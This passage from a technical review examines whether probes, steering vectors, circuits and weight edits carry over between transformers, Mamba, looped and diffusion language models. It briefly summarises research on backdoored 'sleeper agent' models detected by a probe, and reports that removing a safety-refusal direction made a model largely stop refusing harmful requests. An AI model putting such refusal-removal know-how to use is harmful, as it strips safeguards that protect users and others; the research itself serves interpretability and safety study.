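These experiments vary the model family and type of data more than the architecture. The language models, Qwen3-VL and the image classifiers are all transformers. SDXL's image network is a U-Net, but the researchers added the vectors to the output of its text encoders, which are also transformers.

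The exception is a convolutional network for classifying video, which has no attention. It agreed with five families of video transformer at least as well as they agreed with each other. Rotations fitted on 318 actions also worked between the two architectures on 80 others. However, all these networks learned to assign the same 400 action labels, which probably pushed them towards similar directions. Murphy and Brostow did not test a recurrent or state space language model.

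The training objective also mattered. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are image models that learn without labels. With a simple classifier trained on top, their directions agreed less with those of language models than when the networks below the classifier had random weights. The DINO models' ordinary activations still agreed with those of language models.

### Why similar predictions could imply similar representations

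There is also a mathematical argument that applies to any architecture. Murphy and Brostow cite proofs that models trained to predict the same distribution have the same representations up to an invertible linear map. Such results are called identifiability results, and the basic argument is short. A language model gives token y after text x the probability

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

where f(x) is the final vector and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Comparing y with a reference token y₀ removes Z(x):

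log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

If models A and B give the same probabilities, the left-hand side is the same for both. Suppose that their final vectors both have length d. Choose d tokens and put the differences g(y) − g(y₀) into the columns of two matrices, D_A and D_B. Then

D_Aᵀ f_A(x) = D_Bᵀ f_B(x)

and, if D_A is invertible,

f_A(x) = (D_Aᵀ)⁻¹ D_Bᵀ f_B(x)

The same matrix works for every text, so a linear map converts one model's final vectors into the other's. If D_B is invertible too, the map also works in reverse. The derivation makes no assumption about the layers that produce f(x), so it holds for Mamba as well as for a transformer. But real models often fail to meet its conditions:

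- The models must give the same probabilities for every text. Real models only come close, and inverting D_Aᵀ can turn small differences in prediction into large differences in representation.
- The models must use the same tokens. Pythia and Mamba do, but many model families have their own tokenizers.
- The output vectors must vary in all d dimensions. Otherwise, the final vector can contain information that doesn't affect the model's predictions and has no counterpart in the other model.
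- The result covers only the final vector. Researchers usually steer and probe the middle layers, where two models can work towards the same prediction in different ways.

A linear map need not be a rotation, so the argument does not explain why a rotation works. Part of the answer may be normalization. Most language models rescale the residual vector before each layer reads it, and Murphy and Brostow prove that after this step, the next layer's weights can't compensate for stretching the coordinates. The angles between a model's directions are therefore meaningful, but the proof does not show that two models must have the same angles. Rotations also worked no worse in image classifiers that Murphy and Brostow trained without normalization layers. They suggest that the models' angles agree because the models learn the same relationships between concepts, as the platonic hypothesis predicts,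 but they leave testing this to future work.

### Disputes about how to measure convergence

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that common measures make large models look too similar. If two models have unrelated activations with widths d_A and d_B, and every dimension is independent with variance one, then

expected ‖X_B X_Aᵀ / (n − 1)‖² = d_A d_B / (n − 1)

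CKA between unrelated models is not zero, and it rises as the models become wider relative to the number of inputs. Depth can also raise the reported score, because researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the highest result. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers, which give 900 chances of a high score.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling which image goes with which caption and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They take τ, the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled analyses exceed, and rescale the real score s:

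calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

For example, a raw score of 0.4 becomes 0.14 if τ is 0.3. After this correction, the correlation between language models' ability and their CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They think this refines the platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it.

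In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also question the agreement between neighbours. Among 1,024 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 per cent, and they can still be quite different from it. Two models may both place a car nearest to another car only because the set contains nothing closer. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same model of car for the language model.

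When the collection grew to 15 million captioned images, the score between image and text models for k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that process the same type of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure does not cause the drop. Agreement between images and text stayed stable when the neighbourhood always contained the closest 1 per cent of the collection. Koepke and colleagues therefore think that image and text models share broad categories but organize the details differently. They also found that recent language models did not continue the original trend towards greater alignment on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

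Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues reply in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) that the trend does continue for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough. But they agree that an image model and a text model are much less similar than two models of the same type of data. Koepke and colleagues had also tried longer captions and found the benefit levelled off after 100 to 250 words.

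This dispute is mostly about whether images and text lead to the same representation. A transformer and a Mamba that read the same text are an easier case, because both receive the same information. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models captions for pictures of the same kind of object, and the models' similarity rankings had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 across families.

The problems that Gröger and colleagues identified also don't explain Murphy and Brostow's score of 0.78, because Murphy and Brostow corrected CKA for chance and compared layers at fixed depths instead of choosing the best pair. But CKA depends mainly on the largest directions of variation, so models with a high score can still differ in detail. When Murphy and Brostow steered each model with its own vector for the same word, the side effects in different families correlated at only about 0.44 to 0.51.

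### Concepts that are not single directions

Networks can store information in ways other than as directions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older recurrent design, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. The smallest networks stored every position in the same dimensions, with each position distinguished by its magnitude.

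Suppose that symbol a is (1, 0), symbol b is (0, 1), and each position has a tenth of the weight of the one before. The sequence "a b a" becomes

(1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The network outputs the largest component, a, and subtracts it to find b, then subtracts b to find the last a. A dot product with the direction for a gives 1.01, which combines contributions from the first and third positions. No single direction isolates the third symbol, so neither a linear probe nor an ordinary steering vector would work for it.

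Csordás and colleagues tested this explanation by trying to replace one or more symbols in the stored sequence. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the network then produced the intended sequence, for states of different sizes.

| Assumed storage | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
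| Separate directions for each pair of neighbours | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Different sizes for each position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The smallest networks had too few dimensions to give every combination of symbol and position its own direction. Larger networks with the same architecture did use directions, so lack of space rather than recurrence itself kept the smallest ones from using them. The size-based edit also worked in the larger networks, so a successful edit doesn't prove that a network stores information in the way the edit assumes.

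This disproves the strong claim that networks represent everything as directions. Probes and steering vectors depend only on the weaker claim that networks represent the concepts researchers care about as directions. The task is also artificial, and Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers or state space models. But they point out that large language models have many more features than dimensions and may face similar pressure to save space.

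Some concepts may need several dimensions. For example, if a model places the days of the week around a circle, one direction can't describe them all. Csordás and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues, who found features in language models that do not reduce to one dimension. Csordás and colleagues also cite a reply by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who argued that features need not be one-dimensional and that linearity is the more important part of the hypothesis.

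In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, for example, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed steering vectors for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, including refusing harmful requests, declining tasks the model cannot do and asking for missing information. The cosine similarities between the vectors were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

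Adding any of the 11 vectors nevertheless had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and harmless requests. The vectors mainly changed how it refused, such as by citing a policy or asking for more context. Removing a direction separated the types of refusal more clearly. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests but still declined about 30 to 50 per cent of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities.

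The refusal direction that Bosco and Srinivasan transferred from a transformer to Falcon-Mamba may therefore change how often both models refuse, even if they distinguish between reasons for refusing quite differently.

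## Does the contrast depend on which models were tested and how success was counted?

The contrast depends partly on both. Most circuit searches and fact edits also work when researchers rerun them on a new language model architecture, so much of the contrast disappears when both kinds of method are judged by the same standard. Mechanism-level methods still need more redesign, and their finished results are harder to move between models. The choice of models matters too, because nearly all the models tested have a residual stream and were trained on similar text.

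### Three explanations

One explanation is that all capable networks learn the same concepts and represent them as directions. If so, probes and steering vectors should work in any capable network, even one without a residual stream or one trained on something other than text prediction. Complex concepts such as deception should also carry over, and the match between networks should improve as they become more capable.

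Another possible explanation is that the tested networks happen to be alike. Paulo and colleagues compared Mamba and BTLM, which both have a residual stream and were trained on the same text to predict the next token. If such similarities explain the results, the methods should work less well on a model that lacks one of them. Some evidence already supports this, since the steering recipe that worked on the diffusion model SEDD badly damaged the fluency of MDLM, which differs from SEDD only in its loss function.

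Researchers may also judge the two kinds of method by different standards. Someone who trains a new probe on Mamba reports that probing transfers, while someone who has to find a new circuit there may report that the old circuit did not transfer. If this explains the contrast, the contrast should shrink when both kinds of method are scored the same way. More than one of these explanations could be true.

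### Scoring both kinds of method the same way

Paulo and colleagues trained their Mamba probes from scratch, so they reused only the procedure from work on transformers. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso likewise used a search procedure from transformer research to find a new circuit in Mamba. If a retrained probe counts as a transfer, a circuit found this way should too.

The standard for success also differs. A probe succeeds if its AUROC is well above 0.5, and a steering vector succeeds if it shifts a probability at the best layer. In Mamba, that shift was at most about 0.15. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso required their circuit to keep at least 85 per cent accuracy.

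The table scores the main results by the three senses of transfer. "Untested" means that none of the studies described so far tried it.

| Method | New architecture | Recipe transfer | Result transfer | Shared structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Mamba | Yes (Paulo and colleagues) | Yes, through a fitted rotation (Bosco and Srinivasan) | Likely, since most features match in two small models (Wang and colleagues) |
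| Steering vector | Mamba and RWKV | Yes, often with smaller effects (Paulo and colleagues) | Yes for refusal in Falcon-Mamba, less clearly in RWKV-6 (Bosco and Srinivasan) | Unclear, since different vectors can have similar effects |
| Steering vector | Diffusion language models | Varies by model (*Steering Without Breaking*) | No effect without a map (Shnaidman and colleagues) | Unclear |
| Induction circuit | Mamba | Yes, for the search (Wang and colleagues) | No, since the layers and token position differ | Partial, since the steps match |
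| Name-tracking circuit | Mamba | Yes, for the search (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso) | Untested | Unclear |
| Retrieval heads | Mamba models | Yes, with a new definition of a head (Bick and colleagues) | Only into a model trained to imitate the source | Partial |
| Attention knockout | Mamba | Partly, because the convolution leaks (Sen Sharma and colleagues) | Untested | Partial (Endy and colleagues) |
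| ROME | Mamba | Yes, after a search over three matrices (Sen Sharma and colleagues) | Untested | Partial, since the token matches but not the component |
| MEMIT | Diffusion language models | Yes for one-token answers, less for longer ones (Park and Jo) | Untested | Likely, since the token and rough depth match |
| Cross-attention edit | Flux | Partly, with results that vary between teams | Untested | Unclear |
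| Direction removed from text values | Flux | Weakly, until redesigned (*Uni-AdaVD*) | Untested | Unclear |

The two kinds of method have similar records on recipe transfer. Attention knockout and cross-attention edits had problems, but steering also gave mixed results on diffusion language models. On Flux, AdaVD, which removes a direction, lost more of its effect than UCE, which edits weights. A good part of the contrast therefore comes from judging the two kinds of method by different standards.

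The choice of models and the way success was counted don't explain why circuits and component edits take more work to carry over. To steer Mamba's residual stream, a researcher chooses a layer and a strength, as in a transformer. To cut a link between two tokens, the researcher has to derive Mamba's implicit attention weights and then deal with the convolution. Some failures are also too severe to be explained by scoring, such as Z-Image producing noise after researchers fine-tuned its shared weights.

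The largest gap is in result transfer. Directions often keep much of their effect after researchers fit a map between two models, whereas components have moved only in special cases. But researchers have rarely given components the same help. With the maps M and N between models A and B, one could place an attention head H from A inside B by translating its input and output:

Δh_B = M H(N h_B + c)

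Here H acts on the translated activations at all token positions and adds Δh_B to B's residual stream. A fair comparison would test this as often as researchers test directions. Zeng and colleagues came closest when they successfully transplanted recurrent blocks between two hybrids.

Studies that compare structure across models also differ in their baselines. Wang and colleagues could compare the feature match between Mamba and Pythia with the match between two Pythias trained from different seeds. Circuit studies seldom include a retrained copy of the same transformer. Without one, we can't tell whether the circuits in Mamba and GPT-2 differ more than those in two separately trained copies of GPT-2.

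### What a successful probe proves

A probe can succeed even if the model's later layers never use what it reads, as Barez and colleagues stress.

Wide layers make it easy to fit a probe. Suppose that a layer has d dimensions and a researcher has n labelled examples, with n no larger than d. If their activations h₁, …, hₙ are linearly independent, the equations

w·hᵢ = yᵢ

have an exact solution for any labels yᵢ. A linear probe on 4,096 dimensions can therefore fit 4,000 random labels perfectly. Testing it on new examples would reveal the problem.

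New examples don't help if the network makes a concept readable by accident. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, and let the concept be "exactly one of them is 1". No linear probe on x₁ and x₂ alone can read this. But if the layer also contains a unit r = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), the sum

x₁ + x₂ − 2r

is 1 when the concept is true and 0 when it is false. A probe that learns these weights will be right on every input, even if nothing later in the network combines the three numbers in this way. A wide layer contains many nonlinear units, and some will allow such combinations even with random weights.

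Several checks guard against these problems, most of them recommended by Barez and colleagues.

| Possible reason for a high score | Check |
|---|---|
| The probe can fit arbitrary labels | Train it on random labels as well, and subtract that accuracy from the real one |
| Any wide network would make the concept readable | Probe the same architecture with random weights |
| A complex probe computes the concept itself | Use a linear probe, or penalize complexity |
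| The probe reads something that merely accompanies the concept | Test on examples where the two come apart |
| The model contains the information but ignores it | Change or erase the information and measure the model's behaviour |

The comparison with random weights is the most useful test of whether networks learn the same concepts, because it separates what training adds from what the architecture and input provide. Murphy and Brostow used it to show that training makes different models' directions for single words agree more closely.

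A monitor can be useful whether or not the model uses the direction the monitor reads. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. A direction computed as the difference between average activations on simple questions, such as whether the model is doing something dangerous, detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. This result gives little evidence, though, about whether two architectures work alike.

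### State tracking in five architectures

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, examined how far probes reveal what a model uses. The study trained small four-layer models of five kinds: a transformer, Mamba, Mamba-2, and two older recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU. Each model had to keep track of something as it read a sequence:

- In the parity task, it was whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even.
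- In the permutation task, it was the current order of three objects after a series of rearrangements.
- In the bracket task, it was how many brackets were still open.

The table shows how well a linear probe could read the answer at different layers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Parity, layer 1 | Parity, layer 3 | Parity, layer 4 | Brackets, layer 1 | Brackets, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
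| Transformer | 0.11 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mamba | 0.11 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| LSTM | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| GRU | 0.43 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The task affected where information became readable more than the architecture did. Bracket depth was readable almost from the first layer in every model, while parity became fully readable only at the end. The GRU was a partial exception, since parity was fully readable from the first layer in one of its four training runs. Jiang offers this pattern as the motivation for the study rather than a firm result, because it covers only three tasks.

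In a more controlled experiment, Jiang kept the bracket sequences the same and changed only what the models learned to predict. Some predicted the number of open brackets (the depth), and others predicted the type of the innermost open bracket. Jiang probed all of them for bracket type, where guessing scores 0.5. At the third layer, the probe scored 0.96 in the transformer and 0.80 in Mamba when the models had learned to predict type, but only 0.54 and 0.50 when they had learned to predict depth. Both architectures represented what their training required, which suggests that similar training explains some of the similarity between models.

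### Does the model use what the probe reads?

To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers often delete the probe's direction w, scaled to length one:

h′ = h − (h·w)w

If the model then fails at its task, they conclude that it needed the concept. Jiang trained a new probe on h′ and found the information was still there. In Mamba's last layer on the parity task, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after.

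Deleting a probe's direction may not show whether the model needs the information the probe reads, because the layer may also store it elsewhere. Suppose a layer stores the value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second copy. The model fails if later layers use the first copy, even though y is still available, and succeeds if they use the second, even though it depends on y.

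Jiang therefore used an existing method, iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes its direction until no linear probe beats chance or a limit is reached. Jiang also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. On parity and permutations, deleting one direction had reduced the models' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent. Deleting the whole set reduced it by 78 to 98 per cent in nine of the ten combinations of model and task, compared with at most 4 per cent for random directions. The models therefore did depend on the information, although the usual test of deleting one direction had failed to show it.

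The exception was Mamba on parity, where the loss averaged 46 per cent and varied widely. In one training run, no linear probe could find the parity after the deletion, yet Mamba still solved the task. It may have used a nonlinear encoding or information from elsewhere.

Jiang also fine-tuned larger pretrained models and compared the layer where a probe worked best with the layer where deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy most. The table shows results for the bracket task, with layers numbered from 0 and drops in accuracy given as a share of above-chance accuracy.

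| Model | Most readable layer | Loss there | Most sensitive layer | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 19% | 7 | 30% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 4% | 9 | 21% |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46% |

A researcher who intervened on Mamba's most readable layer would have seen almost no effect. In Pythia-160M, however, the most readable layer was also the one where deletion had the largest effect on parity and permutations. The losses also come from deleting a single direction, the test that Jiang criticizes, so they show where a model is sensitive to that deletion rather than where it uses the concept.

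An earlier analysis wrongly suggested that pretrained Mamba had no sensitive layer, because it fitted the probe to one vector and changed another. This happened because Mamba's code returns each block's output separately from the residual stream, so a researcher who saves only the stream reads it one block too early. Some reported differences between architectures could have similar causes.

Findings about components also depended on the task. Mamba's short convolution is central to its induction circuit, but not to everything the model does. Removing it lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on permutations and 6.8 on parity, but had no clear effect on brackets.

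### What a successful steering vector proves

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) states that adding a steering direction should produce the behaviour and removing it should suppress the behaviour. Most of the cross-architecture studies applied a lower standard. Jiang's results complicate the second requirement, because removing one direction may leave the information in place.

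Even strong steering can work differently from the way a model normally performs a task. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared the two in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They gave a Llama model English-to-Spanish translation examples with shuffled answers, then tried to restore correct translation. They did the same with a Qwen model on putting verbs into the past tense.

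Copying the activation from a correct prompt into one layer achieved less than 2 per cent of the effect of copying it into all the remaining layers. Steering vectors achieved 82 per cent in Llama and 54 per cent in Qwen, but they were 26 and 77 times as long, respectively, as the natural difference between the two prompts, so they did not recreate the model's normal state at that layer. The researchers picked two settings where steering worked well, so other cases may differ.

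They also ran a stronger test. They trained models to write down a running state after each move in a sequence, then changed the internal representation of one state without changing the written text. The models applied the next move to the edited state 80 per cent of the time on one version of the task and 91 per cent on another, compared with about 2 per cent for random edits of the same kind. A test like this on Mamba would show more about shared structure than checking whether its answers change.

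Steering also relies on mechanisms that differ between architectures, even though the steering method itself can carry over. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found that refusal vectors act mainly through what attention heads copy, not through where the heads attend. Freezing all the attention scores reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83 per cent across three model families. Mamba has no attention heads, so a refusal vector in Mamba must act through something else.

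### Looped transformers

Apart from reusing their layers, looped transformers are mostly familiar, so they test whether the methods need a single pass through distinct layers.

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid asked Ouro, a looped transformer, about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". Ouro represented the unstated concept "Italy" from the second loop onwards, but a linear map from one loop to the next did not preserve it. Ouro is trained to predict the next token at the end of every loop, and Wang and Reid conclude that each loop turns its results into a prediction, from which the next loop rebuilds the concept. To change the concept permanently, they had to edit every remaining loop.

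Huginn has no such requirement, and it receives the encoded prompt again at every repetition. Concepts stayed readable throughout, but edits worked only when made within about two repetitions of the point the researchers were trying to influence. When they replaced the encoded prompt partway through, as late as the twelfth of 16 repetitions, Huginn switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests.

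*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference after adding random noise at the start of the loop. Noise four times as large as the starting state reduced Ouro's output to broken or unrelated text. Models that reread the prompt, including Huginn, were largely unaffected by noise 50 times as large. The effect of a steering vector added once at the start would probably fade in these models too, although a steering vector is less random than noise.

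Probes needed less adjustment. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trained probes on Ouro's early reasoning to predict whether its answer would be correct. Probes from the second or third loop worked on the fourth with no measurable drop in score, while those from the first loop scored 0.11 to 0.21 lower on the fourth. The probes also worked on related Ouro models without retraining. These results are compatible with the loss of "Italy" between loops, because each loop can rebuild a concept in much the same coordinates even if no linear map carries it across.

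Some findings about components also held. Olszowiec and colleagues found that attention heads kept their roles from loop to loop in all eight looped models they studied, which came from four families. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) measured how widely each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens. Within each loop, Ouro's pattern closely resembled that of the Llama family, but Huginn's resembled no known ordinary transformer. They attribute Huginn's unusual pattern to its normalization of the residual stream at every layer. If they are right, one design choice can determine how much structure two transformers share, which favours the explanation that the tested models happen to be alike.

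Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, show how closely directions and mechanisms can be connected. They trained a small looped transformer to follow paths through a graph, froze it, and then trained a linear map J to change the state h entering the next loop:

h(t+1) = F(J(h(t)))

F is the frozen block of layers. With one version of J, the next loop moved one step along the path in 99.6 per cent of cases, compared with 48.2 per cent without it. With another version, the loop moved two steps in 98.2 per cent of cases.

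Much of this effect passed through attention. In a language task on Ouro, the steered model answered 251 of 256 questions correctly and the unsteered model none. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 heads from the steered run into the unsteered one gave 248 correct answers. Cheng and colleagues found that attention patterns mattered little for refusal, probably because refusing doesn't require the model to look up a different token. Training the graph models differently also changed which steps J could produce, so the map seems to select computations the model has already learned.

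Some looped models also carry information in the overall size of their activations, which most readouts remove by normalizing first. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (2026) found that in two small looped models, this size still affected later loops and drifted as the model ran. A probe on normalized activations would miss it, just as an ordinary probe would miss the sequences stored by magnitude in the small GRUs that Csordás and colleagues studied.

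### Latent reasoning

Latent reasoning models work through a problem in vectors instead of words. Coconut and CODI, two methods for training them, feed the model's final vector back in as its next input. Researchers have found patterns in these vectors that resemble reasoning, such as intermediate results in arithmetic.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained versions of GPT-2 small with both methods and compared them with a control that used learned placeholder tokens instead of feeding vectors back. The control showed similar patterns, so the patterns were not evidence of the proposed mechanism. The researchers then removed the latent steps. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

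| Model | Graph task | Without latent steps | Arithmetic | Without latent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Placeholder control | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Coconut didn't need its latent steps for the graph task, even though a probe could find plausible reasoning in them, but it depended on them heavily for arithmetic. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) describes its latent tokens as mostly placeholders, which fits the graph task but not the arithmetic. A readout that appears to transfer to a latent reasoning model may therefore show nothing about how the model reasons, depending on the task.

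### Other missing tests

Jiang built LSTMs and GRUs with residual connections and probed the resulting stream, so those results don't show that probes work without one. An older study is more informative. Barez and colleagues credit Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) with first using a trained probe to steer a model, an LSTM that tracked whether a subject was singular or plural. This suggests that directions can work without a transformer's residual stream, at least for a simple grammatical feature. The two architectures are still partly similar, since an LSTM also updates its memory by addition, although over time rather than from layer to layer.

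Wang and Reid could read unstated concepts from Mamba-2's recurrent state better than from its residual stream, so readable directions also exist outside the stream. But those directions may originate in the stream, because for fixed gates the state is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, which come from the stream. Jiang did not probe the recurrent state.

The evidence is thinnest for complex concepts in large models. Bonás and colleagues transferred directions for unsafe tool calls to Llama 3.1 70B, but that model is still a transformer. Jiang's largest layer-by-layer test of deletions used a 410-million-parameter model and a bracket-counting task.

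Testing whether directions transfer because all capable networks learn the same concepts or because the models had similar training would take at least four large models: a transformer and a recurrent model trained on one collection of text, and another such pair trained on a very different collection. Researchers could fit rotations between the models on neutral text, then use them to carry over directions for a concept such as deception. If all capable networks learn the same concepts, the directions should transfer about as well between models trained on different collections as between models trained on the same one. If similar training explains the results, they should transfer much better between models trained on the same collection.
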